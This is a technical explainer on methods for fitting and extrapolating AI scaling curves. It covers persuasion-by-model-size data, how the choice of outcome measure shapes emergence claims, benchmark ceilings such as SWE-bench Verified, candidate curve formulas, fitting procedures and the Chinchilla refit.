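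The increase is less informative than it looks, because assuming that the largest models are even larger flattens the curve even if their scores stay the same. Suppose the two commercial models are 1.8 points more persuasive than the models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, as the estimated slope predicts for a size of 300 billion. If they do have 300 billion parameters, that gain comes from a roughly fourfold increase in size, which is 2.9 points per tenfold increase. If they have 1.7 trillion, it comes from a 24-fold increase, which is only about 1.3 points per tenfold increase.

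The effect would appear even if the true relationship were straight. If all 24 models lay exactly on the estimated line, with the commercial pair at 300 billion, moving only that pair to 1.7 trillion and refitting a straight line, with equal weight for each model, would lower the slope from 1.26 to about 1.09. The new line would be about 0.6 points too low near 70 billion and about 1 point too high at the commercial pair. An S-shaped curve can bend to remove these errors, so it would fit better than a straight line. Better AIC scores for the S-shaped curve after the move are therefore expected whether or not persuasion is leveling off.

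The paper takes its figure of 1.7 trillion parameters from The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), which relays unconfirmed claims about the original GPT-4. The first claim was 1.76 trillion parameters in total. A later one, from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, was about 1.8 trillion in total, with 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which process each token. KDnuggets (2023), summarizing the same details, puts the number used per token at about 280 billion, which is roughly two experts plus 55 billion parameters that all tokens share.

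The paper defines size as active parameters. By that definition, 300 billion is close to the rumored figure for GPT-4, while 1.7 trillion is a total count and doesn't belong on the same axis. The axis could be relabeled to show total parameters, since the open models have the same position on either count. But part of the curve's bend could then come from comparing dense models with mixtures of experts, whose parameters each contribute less. A forecast to 3 trillion would also extend the data by a factor of less than two, instead of ten, because the largest models would be at 1.7 trillion rather than 300 billion.

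The leak does offer some support for a bend if the axis is compute. It reports that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, which with 280 billion active parameters implies roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 26 times as many as for Llama 2 70B. The two models' total parameter counts differ by about the same factor. A compute axis would also spread out the smaller models, so only a full refit could show whether the curve still levels off.

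This reasoning relies on a rumor about GPT-4, but the study tested GPT-4 Turbo, and the rumor includes no information about Claude 3 Opus. The tested models may also have had fewer than 300 billion active parameters. The Decoder reports speculation by Soumith Chintala, a founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, that OpenAI might already have merged GPT-4 into a smaller model to save computing costs. If the tested models were smaller than 300 billion, their scores would belong further to the left, and the top of the curve would be steeper. Hackenburg and colleagues report only larger alternative sizes, which strengthen the case for diminishing returns.

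Ordinary curve fitting treats the sizes on the horizontal axis as exact. Random errors in them would, on average, make a straight line too flat. An error shared by the only two models at one end can matter more, because it can create or hide a bend. Neither the confidence interval for the slope nor the AIC scores account for this uncertainty. A forecaster could repeat the analysis with a range of plausible sizes for those two models, including some below 300 billion, and report how much the forecast changes. Leaving them out would avoid the guess, but the largest remaining model has 72 billion parameters, so a forecast to 3 trillion would extrapolate to about 42 times that size.

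## Choosing the outcome measure

The shape of a size curve also depends on how researchers score the capability. Some tasks, such as long calculations, have many steps, and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes all *n* steps correctly with probability *p*ⁿ. The table below describes four imaginary models, each ten times the size of the one before and making a tenth as many mistakes per step. Real models improve far more slowly with size, but round numbers make the effect easy to see.

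| Model size | Accuracy per step | Log-odds of a correct step | Success on 100-step tasks | Task length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 90% | 2.2 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 10 billion | 99% | 4.6 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 100 billion | 99.9% | 6.9 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 1 trillion | 99.99% | 9.2 | 99% | 6,931 steps |

Accuracy per step rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, as if the capability were close to its limit. Success on 100-step tasks starts near zero, rises sharply and then flattens. The log-odds, explained below, rise almost steadily, while the task length grows tenfold each time. All of these columns describe the same models, so a bend in a curve may come from the choice of score rather than from the models.

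### Floors, ceilings and log-odds

Many capability scores have a fixed minimum and maximum. On a test with four options per question, a model that guesses at random gets about 25 percent, so the useful part of the scale runs from 25 to 100. A score of 40 percent is only a fifth of the way up that range. Near the bottom, a model can improve without any visible change in its score, and near the top, the score has little room to rise. A bounded score therefore tends to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted over a wide range of model sizes, even if the underlying ability grows steadily.

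Researchers can partly undo this with a logit transformation, which replaces a probability *p* with its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A probability of 50 percent becomes 0, 90 percent becomes 2.2 and 99 percent becomes 4.6. The transformation stretches both ends of the scale, so going from 99 to 99.9 percent counts for about as much as going from 90 to 99. Researchers can then fit a straight line to the log-odds and convert its forecasts back into percentages, which will never exceed 100.

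The stretching also magnifies noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model with 999 correct answers has log-odds of 6.9, and one with 998 has 6.2. That one answer shifts the log-odds as much as about 170 answers would near the middle of the scale. The transformation also assumes that scores can range from 0 to 100 percent. If guessing sets a higher floor, or faulty questions set a lower ceiling, the researcher has to include those limits in the formula.

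### Long tasks magnify small gains

To find the length that a model completes half the time, set *p*ⁿ equal to 0.5 and solve for *n*:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*.

Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the task from about 69 steps to 693. When *p* is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The effect is slight at low accuracy, where raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.6 lengthens the task from 1 step to only 1.4.

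*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. To double the task length from 64 steps to 128, accuracy per step has to rise from 98.9 to 99.5 percent, and the next doubling requires half that increase. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy per step improves by ever smaller amounts.

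"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" used a deliberately simple task to test how reliably models carry out a plan over many turns. The prompt gave the model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, the researchers could attribute failures to unreliable execution. They tested Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains did not seem to diminish with size, although the researchers declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family.

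Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant error rate of 1 percent, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the task went on. Longer input accounts for part of this. To look for another cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. It may occur because models learn in pre-training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a run of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

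Scale helped with long inputs but not with self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Post-training can thus change how single-step accuracy translates into task length, which a forecaster who measures only single steps would miss. The formula can also underestimate task length, because on some real tasks a model can correct its mistakes.

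Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps leading models could complete in one reply with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If errors were independent, this fivefold difference in length would correspond to a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step, 99.99 percent compared with 99.95 percent.

Task length is the better measure for someone who wants to know how much work a model can do unsupervised. But it gives no reason to expect hidden gains in single-message persuasion, where the shift in opinion is itself the outcome of interest and does not depend on every step in a long chain succeeding.

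### Sudden gains and the choice of score

The same arithmetic is behind a dispute over sudden gains. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of the sudden jumps in capability between smaller and larger models come from how answers are scored. They assume that loss falls smoothly with model size, so the probability of getting any one token right rises smoothly. But if an answer has five tokens and counts only when all five are right, the score is roughly the fifth power of that probability. It stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply.

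They tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the researchers gave credit only for exact answers, the ability to produce longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they instead counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With enough test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. The smallest model in the table above would complete a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred tasks.

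Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92 percent of the abilities earlier researchers had labeled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, which give no credit for a near miss. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by counting an image as correctly reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff. These results are good evidence that the choice of score can create a jump, but they do not show that every jump arises this way, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

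Some jumps still appear with a smoother score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters repeatedly during training. On MMLU and on a Chinese exam called C-Eval, all three scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. The probability the models gave to the correct option, a continuous score, started rising at the same point. A curve fitted only to models with a higher loss would have been flat and predicted no gain.

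Chance can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained to add numbers, using different random seeds to set the starting values of the parameters and other random choices in training. The models' results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. As size increases, more seeds could land in the better cluster, so the average would rise gradually even though any single model either has the ability or lacks it. This matters for forecasts about very large models because developers usually train such a model only once.

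*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Much of the evidence for real transitions comes from changes during a single training run, which differ from jumps between models of different sizes. The safest course is to fit a curve to a continuous score and check separately whether the ability that matters has a threshold.

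The persuasion study's scale from 0 to 100 can detect small shifts, so it is unlikely to produce artificial jumps. But a campaign may care about votes, and a reader whose support for a policy rises from 30 to 40 may still vote against it, so votes may not follow a smooth curve even if agreement does.

### Ceilings that come from the test

A score can also stop rising because of flaws in the test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and has to change the code. Its solution counts only if it passes tests that the model cannot see. The best published score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Earlier gains had been faster, so a reader could easily mistake the slowdown for diminishing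 returns.

OpenAI audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the problems, or about 82. Some tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one required a particular function name, so working solutions that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three, but the description included only one.

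The faulty problems make up about 16 percent of the set. If models could never solve them, scores could not exceed about 84 percent, only 3 points above the best result. But models can exceed this ceiling by passing faulty tests whose solutions they saw in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case it used knowledge of the later software release in its written reasoning. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, the slowdown is not usable evidence about the returns to model size.

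A logit transformation would not fix this unless the researcher knew the true ceiling. Suppose a model goes from solving 90 percent of the sound problems to solving 99 percent, and never passes the faulty ones. Its log-odds rise by 2.4 on the sound problems but by only 0.5 on the full test, where its score goes from about 76 to 83 percent.

One way to estimate a test's ceiling is to grade solutions known to be good. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, did this when it compared the automated tests with the judgment of software project maintainers, who would have accepted only 68 percent of the original human-written fixes. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model whose fixes are accepted 34 percent of the time scores half as well as the human programmers.

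The persuasion study has a similar ceiling in a secondary measure. Hackenburg and colleagues rated every message on whether it was legible, kept to the topic and argued for the assigned side, with a maximum score of 3. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo both scored 3, so a later model could not score higher even if it wrote far better arguments.

### How far readers can move

The persuasive effect can also level off because of the readers. Neither party's average started near an end of the scale, but some individual readers may have started there. If a fifth of readers already give the highest possible answer, a message that moves everyone else by 10 points raises the average by only 8. Other readers may hold their views too firmly for any 200-word message to shift them. This limit on persuasion would come from the audience and the format, so it might not apply to a long conversation with the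 same model.

Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling at about 12 points, averaged across issues, and add that it could be higher for models trained to persuade. Their preprint gives the same figure, but it presented a log-linear curve and no curve with a ceiling. The figure therefore did not originally come from a fitted limit and is best treated as a rough guide.

The choice between attitude levels and effects matters too. A level is the average agreement among a model's readers, and an effect is that average minus the control group's. Hackenburg and colleagues used effects in their main analysis but fitted levels when they compared different curves. For a log-linear curve, this makes no difference to the forecast gain, because adding the control group's average raises the whole line by the same amount. The choice does affect the gain forecast by a simple power law, in which each tenfold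 increase in size multiplies the outcome by the same factor.

Suppose the control group averages 50, and models of 1 and 10 billion parameters have effects of 5 and 8 points. The curves below all pass through both values.

| Curve | Forecast effect at 100 billion (points) | Forecast effect at 1 trillion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law fitted to effects (5, 8) | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Power law fitted to levels (55, 58) | 11.2 | 14.5 |
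| Log-linear curve, fitted to either | 11.0 | 14.0 |

A rise from 5 to 8 is an increase of 60 percent, while a rise from 55 to 58 is one of about 5 percent, so a power law fitted to effects multiplies by a very different factor than one fitted to levels. The power law fitted to levels is almost log-linear, so how well it fits in the persuasion study is little evidence of whether *effects* follow a power law.

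Levels are also noisier than effects. Support for the ten policies differs even among people who read nothing, and by chance one model's readers will include more people assigned to popular policies than another's. If average support varied between policies with a standard deviation of 15 points, this imbalance alone would give a model with 350 readers a standard error of 0.8 points. Effects avoid the problem because each is the difference between readers and a control group on the same issue.

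### Differences between political issues

The average slope is a poor forecast for any particular issue. The estimated slope averages 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size across ten issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 between issues. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of issues have slopes between 0.39 and 2.13, so a tenfold increase in size would add 0.9 to 4.9 points on those issues. About 7 percent of all issues would have no gain or a loss.

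In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues contrast affirmative action, where messages had small effects and returns to model size diminished sharply, with veterans' healthcare, where both were larger. They point out that such returns may differ in percentage points but be similar in proportion. For example, suppose messages move readers by 8 points on one issue and 4 on another, and doubling the model's size adds 1 point on the first and 0.5 on the second. The first gain is twice as large in points, but both effects grow by an eighth.

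The published estimates allow a rough check of whether returns are proportional. If they were exactly proportional, an issue with twice the average effect would also have twice the average slope. Effects and slopes would then vary by the same percentage across issues, and their correlation would be 1. The standard deviation of the effects is 2.32 points, or 40 percent of their average of 5.77, while for the slopes it is 69 percent of the average. The estimated correlation is 0.35. Both comparisons suggest that proportionality explains only part of the variation, but with ten issues the estimates are too uncertain to rule out something close to it.

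The forecast for a single issue depends on whether a larger model increases the effect by a fixed number of points or by a fixed proportion. On average, a tenfold increase in size adds 2.9 points, or about half of the average effect. If current messages move readers by only 2 points on an issue, adding 2.9 points would bring the effect to 4.9 points, while increasing it by half would bring it to about 3.

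Switching to proportions also makes the log-linear curve show diminishing returns, although its returns are steady in points. Each tenfold increase in model size adds a constant 2.9 points, which is a rise of 50 percent at first, then 33 percent, then 25 percent. For elections, points are usually more useful because they measure how far the public moves, whatever the starting effect.

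## Choosing and fitting the candidate curves

A forecast for a larger model depends on the formula a researcher fits to the scores of the tested models. The table gives six common choices. In each, *y* is the score, such as a persuasive effect in points, and *N* is the model's parameter count in billions. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The "gap" is the distance between the current score and the ceiling.

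| Curve | Formula | Ceiling | Gain from a tenfold increase in *N* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | *a* + *b* ln *N* | none | 2.3*b*, always the same |
| Unbounded power law | *aN*^*b* | none | current score × (10^*b* − 1) |
| Power law to a ceiling | *c* − *aN*^(−*b*) | *c* | gap × (1 − 10^(−*b*)) |
| Saturating growth | *cN*/(*k* + *N*) | *c* | about 90% of the gap, once *N* is well above *k* |
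| Logistic | *c*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*N* − *m*))) | *c* | nearly all of the gap, once the curve starts to level off |
| Log-logistic | *c*/(1 + (*k*/*N*)^*b*) | *c* | gap × (1 − 10^(−*b*)), once *N* is well above *k* |

In both the log-linear curve and the unbounded power law, *a* is the score at 1 billion parameters. In the log-linear curve, *b* is the number of points gained for each unit increase in ln *N*, while in the power law it sets a proportional gain. If *b* is 0.08 in the power law, a tenfold increase in size multiplies the score by 1.2, which adds 1 point to a score of 5 and 2 points to a score of 10. Each tenfold increase therefore adds more points than the last, even though the gain per added parameter shrinks. Hackenburg and colleagues included a power law in their comparison, and their published fit scores imply that it had only two constants, so it was almost certainly unbounded.

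In the power law to a ceiling, *a* is the gap to the ceiling at 1 billion parameters, and *b* determines how quickly that gap closes as size increases. A tenfold increase in size closes 21 percent of the remaining gap if *b* is 0.1, and 68 percent if *b* is 0.5. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues has the same shape upside down, with loss falling toward a floor.

The other three curves reach half their ceiling at a particular size, *k* or *m*. In the logistic curve, *r* sets the steepness, and every added billion parameters eventually shrinks the remaining gap to the ceiling by the same proportion. If 10 billion more parameters halve the gap, then going from 100 to 200 billion halves it ten times, leaving about a thousandth of it. The log-logistic curve is a logistic curve over ln *N*, because e^(−*b*(ln *N* − ln *k*)) equals (*k*/*N*)^*b*, and some researchers call it "logistic"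 too. A paper that reports a logistic fit therefore needs to state whether it used *N* or ln *N*.

### How the curves are related

When *b* is 1, the log-logistic formula becomes *c*/(1 + *k*/*N*), which equals *cN*/(*k* + *N*). Saturating growth is therefore a log-logistic curve with the exponent fixed at 1. The score rises steeply, from 9 to 91 percent of the ceiling, as *N* grows a hundredfold from *k*/10 to 10*k*.

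Saturating growth starts from zero at *N* = 0, which is a serious problem when the outcome is a level of agreement instead of an effect. Suppose average agreement is 52 among readers of a 70-million-parameter model's messages and 61 for a 300-billion-parameter model. The curve has to rise from 0 to 52 by 70 million parameters, and if it also passes through 61 at 300 billion, it completes over 90 percent of the rise from 52 to 61 by 1 billion. This probably explains why saturating growth fitted the persuasion data much worse than the other curves did. A researcher can avoid the problem by fitting effects, or by adding a floor equal to the control group's average.

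Near its ceiling, the log-logistic curve behaves like a power law. Write *u* for (*k*/*N*)^*b*. When *N* is far above *k*, *u* is small and 1/(1 + *u*) is close to 1 − *u*, so

*y* ≈ *c* − *ck*^*b* × *N*^(−*b*).

This is the power law to a ceiling with *a* = *ck*^*b*. When the score reaches 90 percent of the ceiling, the approximation is off by about 1 percent of the ceiling.

When *N* is far below *k*, *u* is large, so the curve is close to *c*(*N*/*k*)^*b*, an unbounded power law. Near *k*, the curve is almost straight when plotted against ln *N*, with a slope of *bc*/4. One log-logistic curve can therefore resemble three of the other candidates, depending on which part the tested models cover. If their sizes are all near *k*, a log-linear curve will fit well even though a ceiling exists.

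Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that when a model's error stops falling, the error may have reached its limit or may be on a plateau before its main descent. A researcher who considers only simple power laws will read any flat stretch as a limit.

### One dataset and three forecasts

The following data are illustrative and do not come from any study. They cover eight models with between 100 million and 300 billion parameters, whose persuasive effects rise from 4.9 to 10.0 points with some noise. The columns on the right show least-squares fits of three curves, and the row for 3 trillion parameters is an extrapolation.

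| Parameters (billions) | Invented effect | Log-linear | Unbounded power law | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| 30 | 9.0 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 300 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| Typical error (root mean square) | | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
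| **3,000 (forecast)** | | **11.4** | **12.2** | **11.0** |

With *N* in billions of parameters, the fitted formulas are 6.51 + 0.61 ln *N* for the log-linear curve, 6.45*N*^0.080 for the power law and 13.6/(1 + (1.6/*N*)^0.19) for the log-logistic curve. The curves are within 0.3 points of one another at 300 billion parameters, 1.3 points apart at 3 trillion and about 3 points apart at 30 trillion. The forecast gain from 300 billion to 3 trillion is 1.0 point on the log-logistic curve, 1.4 on the log-linear curve and 2.1 on the power law.

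If each measured effect had a standard error of 0.5 points, nobody could confidently reject any of the three curves. The log-logistic curve has one more constant than the log-linear curve but fits no better, because the data have no clear bend. Its fitted ceiling of 13.6 points looks more precise than the data justify.

### Finding the constants

A researcher first has to define how badly a curve fits. Least squares adds up the squared differences between the measured and fitted scores, so an error of 4 points counts 16 times as much as an error of 1. One odd model can therefore pull the whole curve toward itself. The Huber loss limits that pull by squaring only small errors. For an error *z* and a chosen threshold δ, it is

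*z*²/2 if |*z*| ≤ δ, and δ(|*z*| − δ/2) if |*z*| > δ.

Under the Huber loss with a threshold of 1 point, an error of 4 points counts as 3.5 instead of 8. Hoffmann and colleagues applied this loss to the logarithm of their models' prediction loss, with a threshold of 0.001, or about a tenth of a percent.

For the log-linear curve, a standard formula gives the best constants directly. Curves with an unknown exponent usually need a search. For the log-logistic curve in the table, the search could go as follows:

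1. Read starting values off a plot. The effects reach 10 and may still be rising, so try a ceiling of 12. The effect is about half of that at 0.3 billion parameters, so set *k* to 0.3. The slope is about 0.6, and *bc*/4 has to match it, so set *b* to 0.2.
2. Calculate the eight fitted values and the sum of squared errors, which is 1.02.
3. Run a local optimizer, a program that works out how small changes in each constant would affect the sum, moves the constants in a direction that lowers it, and repeats.
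4. Stop when further steps bring almost no improvement. In this case the sum falls to 0.66, with *c* = 13.6, *k* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.19.
5. Start again from other values and keep the result with the lowest sum.

Repeating the search from different starting values matters because a local optimizer can stop at constants that fit better than nearby values but are not the best overall. Hoffmann and colleagues used 4,500 combinations of starting values. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) note in *Ambiguous Fits* that even this does not guarantee the best fit. Constants that fit almost equally well can also give very different forecasts.

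The search can also be difficult because the constants differ greatly in size. In the loss formula, *A* and *B* are in the hundreds or thousands, while the exponents are fractions. According to *Skaling* (2026), this and a very flat error surface can make common optimizers stop too early. Searching over the logarithms of *A* and *B* helps. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) also describes searching only over the exponents. Once those are fixed, the formula is linear in the other constants, so ordinary regression can find their best values. For the power law to a ceiling, this means searching over *b* alone instead of all three constants.

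Researchers sometimes take logarithms of both sides of an unbounded power law, which turns it into the straight line ln *y* = ln *a* + *b* ln *N*. Ordinary regression can then fit it without a search. But Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, advise against this method because it exaggerates errors at small values. With the invented data, it raises the forecast for 3 trillion parameters from 12.2 to 12.5 points. It also fails for any model whose measured effect is zero or negative, which can easily happen with a very small model.

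### Thousands of readers but only 24 models

When some measurements are more precise than others, analysts usually weight each one by the inverse of its squared standard error, so a measurement with half the standard error gets four times the weight. This is correct if sampling error is the only reason measurements miss the curve. In the persuasion data, differences between models of the same size and between messages also contribute to the misses.

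With a standard deviation of 30 points between answers, sampling error is about 1.6 points for one of the smallest models and 0.6 points for one of the four largest. Weighting by sampling error alone would give the larger model about seven times the weight of the smaller one. Including the other two sources of variation reduces that ratio to 2.3.

Hackenburg and colleagues compared curves by fitting each one to individual readers' answers with nonlinear least squares, instead of using the meta-analysis. This gave each reader equal weight. Because the size bins had equal shares of readers, the four largest models had half the total weight, and the two commercial models alone had a quarter. If the weights included all the sources of variation above, the four largest models would have only about 28 percent.

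Fitting individual answers also overstates how much information the data contain about size. If one model is unusually persuasive for its size, its readers' answers all share that deviation from the curve, so the roughly 19,500 people who read a model's message provide evidence about only 24 models.

A fit that treats all 19,500 answers as independent therefore gives standard errors that are too small and exaggerates the evidence for one curve over another. A researcher can instead fit a curve with random effects for models, messages and issues, as the meta-analysis did for the log-linear curve. A simpler option is to refit the curve on many sets of 24 models, each set drawn at random with replacement from the original 24. The spread of the fitted curves then reflects the number of models. To account for the small number of issues, the researcher would need to resample issues as well.

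### Why the ceiling is hard to locate

If the tested models stop short of the bend, a high ceiling that the curve approaches slowly can fit about as well as a low one that it approaches quickly. For the power law to a ceiling, the slope on a logarithmic axis at any point is

slope = *b* × (*c* − *y*),

the exponent times the remaining gap. Doubling the gap and halving the exponent leaves the slope unchanged. The data usually determine the average score and slope quite well, but these provide only two pieces of information about three constants. The third has to come from how quickly the slope changes, which is hard to measure before the curve has visibly bent.

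The invented data from the previous table illustrate the trade-off. Each row below fixes the exponent and fits the other two constants by regression.

| Exponent *b* | Best ceiling (points) | Typical error (points) | Forecast at 3 trillion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10.6 | 0.42 | 9.9 |
| 0.10 | 13.7 | 0.32 | 10.5 |
| 0.05 | 19.8 | 0.29 | 10.9 |
| 0.02 | 38.2 | 0.29 | 11.2 |
| approaching 0 (log-linear) | none | 0.29 | 11.4 |

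The slope at the average score of 7.55 is almost the same in every row, about 0.61 or 0.62. An exponent of 0.20 fits noticeably worse and implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be slightly less persuasive than the measured 300-billion model. The other rows fit about equally well, but their ceilings range from 13.7 points to unlimited. As *b* approaches zero, *N*^(−*b*) approaches 1 − *b* ln *N*, so the curve becomes log-linear and its ceiling rises without limit.

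The forecasts for 3 trillion parameters vary much less than the ceilings, from 10.5 to 11.4 points in those four rows. Data can therefore help predict the effect of the next tenfold increase in size even when they barely constrain the eventual limit. Researchers who need a forecast for a particular model should report the one for its size and be much more skeptical of the fitted ceiling.

Fits to loss have the same problem. *Skaling* reports that the floor *E* is hard to estimate because changes in the other constants can easily compensate for a different *E*.

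The choice of models can add another ambiguity when a formula includes both parameters and training text. If every model has 20 training tokens per parameter, parameters and text always grow together, and if the exponents α and β are also similar, *A*/*N*^α and *B*/*D*^β shrink at almost the same rate. The fit can then determine their total but not how much each contributes. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that the variance of the poorly determined combination grows as the inverse square of the difference between the exponents. Testing models with several ratios of text to parameters can largely solve the problem, whereas more models at the same ratio would help much less.

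### An error in the Chinchilla fit

The most widely used scaling formula came from a faulty fit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of parameters and text in three ways, the third of which was to fit their loss formula to the results of their training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 runs from a figure in the original paper, reading model size and compute from each dot's position and loss from its color. The color scale limited the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01.

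They left out five runs in which the model had very little training text for its size and an unusually high loss. They then fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs, using the same Huber loss and grid of starting values.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α (exponent for parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
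| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (exponent for text) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The refit has a higher floor and a larger exponent for text, mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over their runs instead of adding it up. The average was hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so further improvements became too small to keep the optimizer running, and it stopped too early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this.

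Early stopping also explained why Hoffmann and colleagues' confidence intervals were extremely narrow. They estimated uncertainty by repeating the fit on resampled data, but the constants hardly moved from their starting values, so all the fits looked alike. They reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best parameter count to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

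Rounding caused a separate error. The paper gives β as 0.28, while the more precise value in its source files is 0.2849. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, using the rounded value makes the text term about 13 percent too large.

The refit resolved a contradiction in the original paper. The published constants implied training a model on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, in line with the other two methods. The refitted constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed that the practical advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

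The corrected constants do change other conclusions. Under the refit, Gopher's shortage of text raised its loss about 2.6 times as much as its shortage of parameters did, rather than five times. Going from Chinchilla to a model with 3 trillion parameters and 60 trillion tokens would lower loss by 0.116, a quarter less than the 0.155 predicted with the original unrounded constants.

The refit is also uncertain. Restoring the five runs it omitted, out of 245, raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, β from 0.37 to 0.45, and *B* from about 2,100 to 12,500. The standard error on the new *B* is about 62,000. The floor and the exponent rise together, as the trade-off between them would suggest.

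### How researchers choose and report curves

Other researchers could find the Chinchilla error because the paper described its fitting method and included a figure with recoverable data. Many papers provide less. Of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, 45 fitted a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted their curves and only 19 shared analysis code. Most papers that reported their number of data points had fewer than 50. Most of the surveyed papers did not meaningfully validate their scaling law, such as by testing its predictions on larger models.

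Li and colleagues also varied the fitting choices. Using the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, they started the search from Hoffmann's published constants, and the optimizer returned almost the same constants. A full grid of starting values found a better fit. A researcher who starts from a well-known result may therefore appear to confirm it only because the search stayed close to it. Changing the optimizer or the measure of misfit also changed the results, in no predictable pattern.

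Even a perfect search does not settle which formula to use. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) studied how loss depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number in a model. They trained 465 models and considered several formulas, six of which appear below with their R² on data left out of the fit. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

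| How lower precision enters the formula | Constants | R² on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of text, separately | 4 | 0.84 |
| Reduces the effective number of parameters | 3 | 0.82 |
| Reduces both, by a shared rule | 3 | 0.79 |
| Multiplies the parameter term by a power law | 2 | 0.75 |
| Reduces the effective amount of text | 3 | 0.74 |
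| Adds a separate power-law term | 2 | 0.71 |

Kumar and colleagues chose the formula with an R² of 0.82 over the one with 0.84 because it had fewer constants and was easier to interpret. They acknowledge that several formulas are likely to fit reasonably well, and that other scaling-law researchers have also used interpretability to choose between plausible fits.

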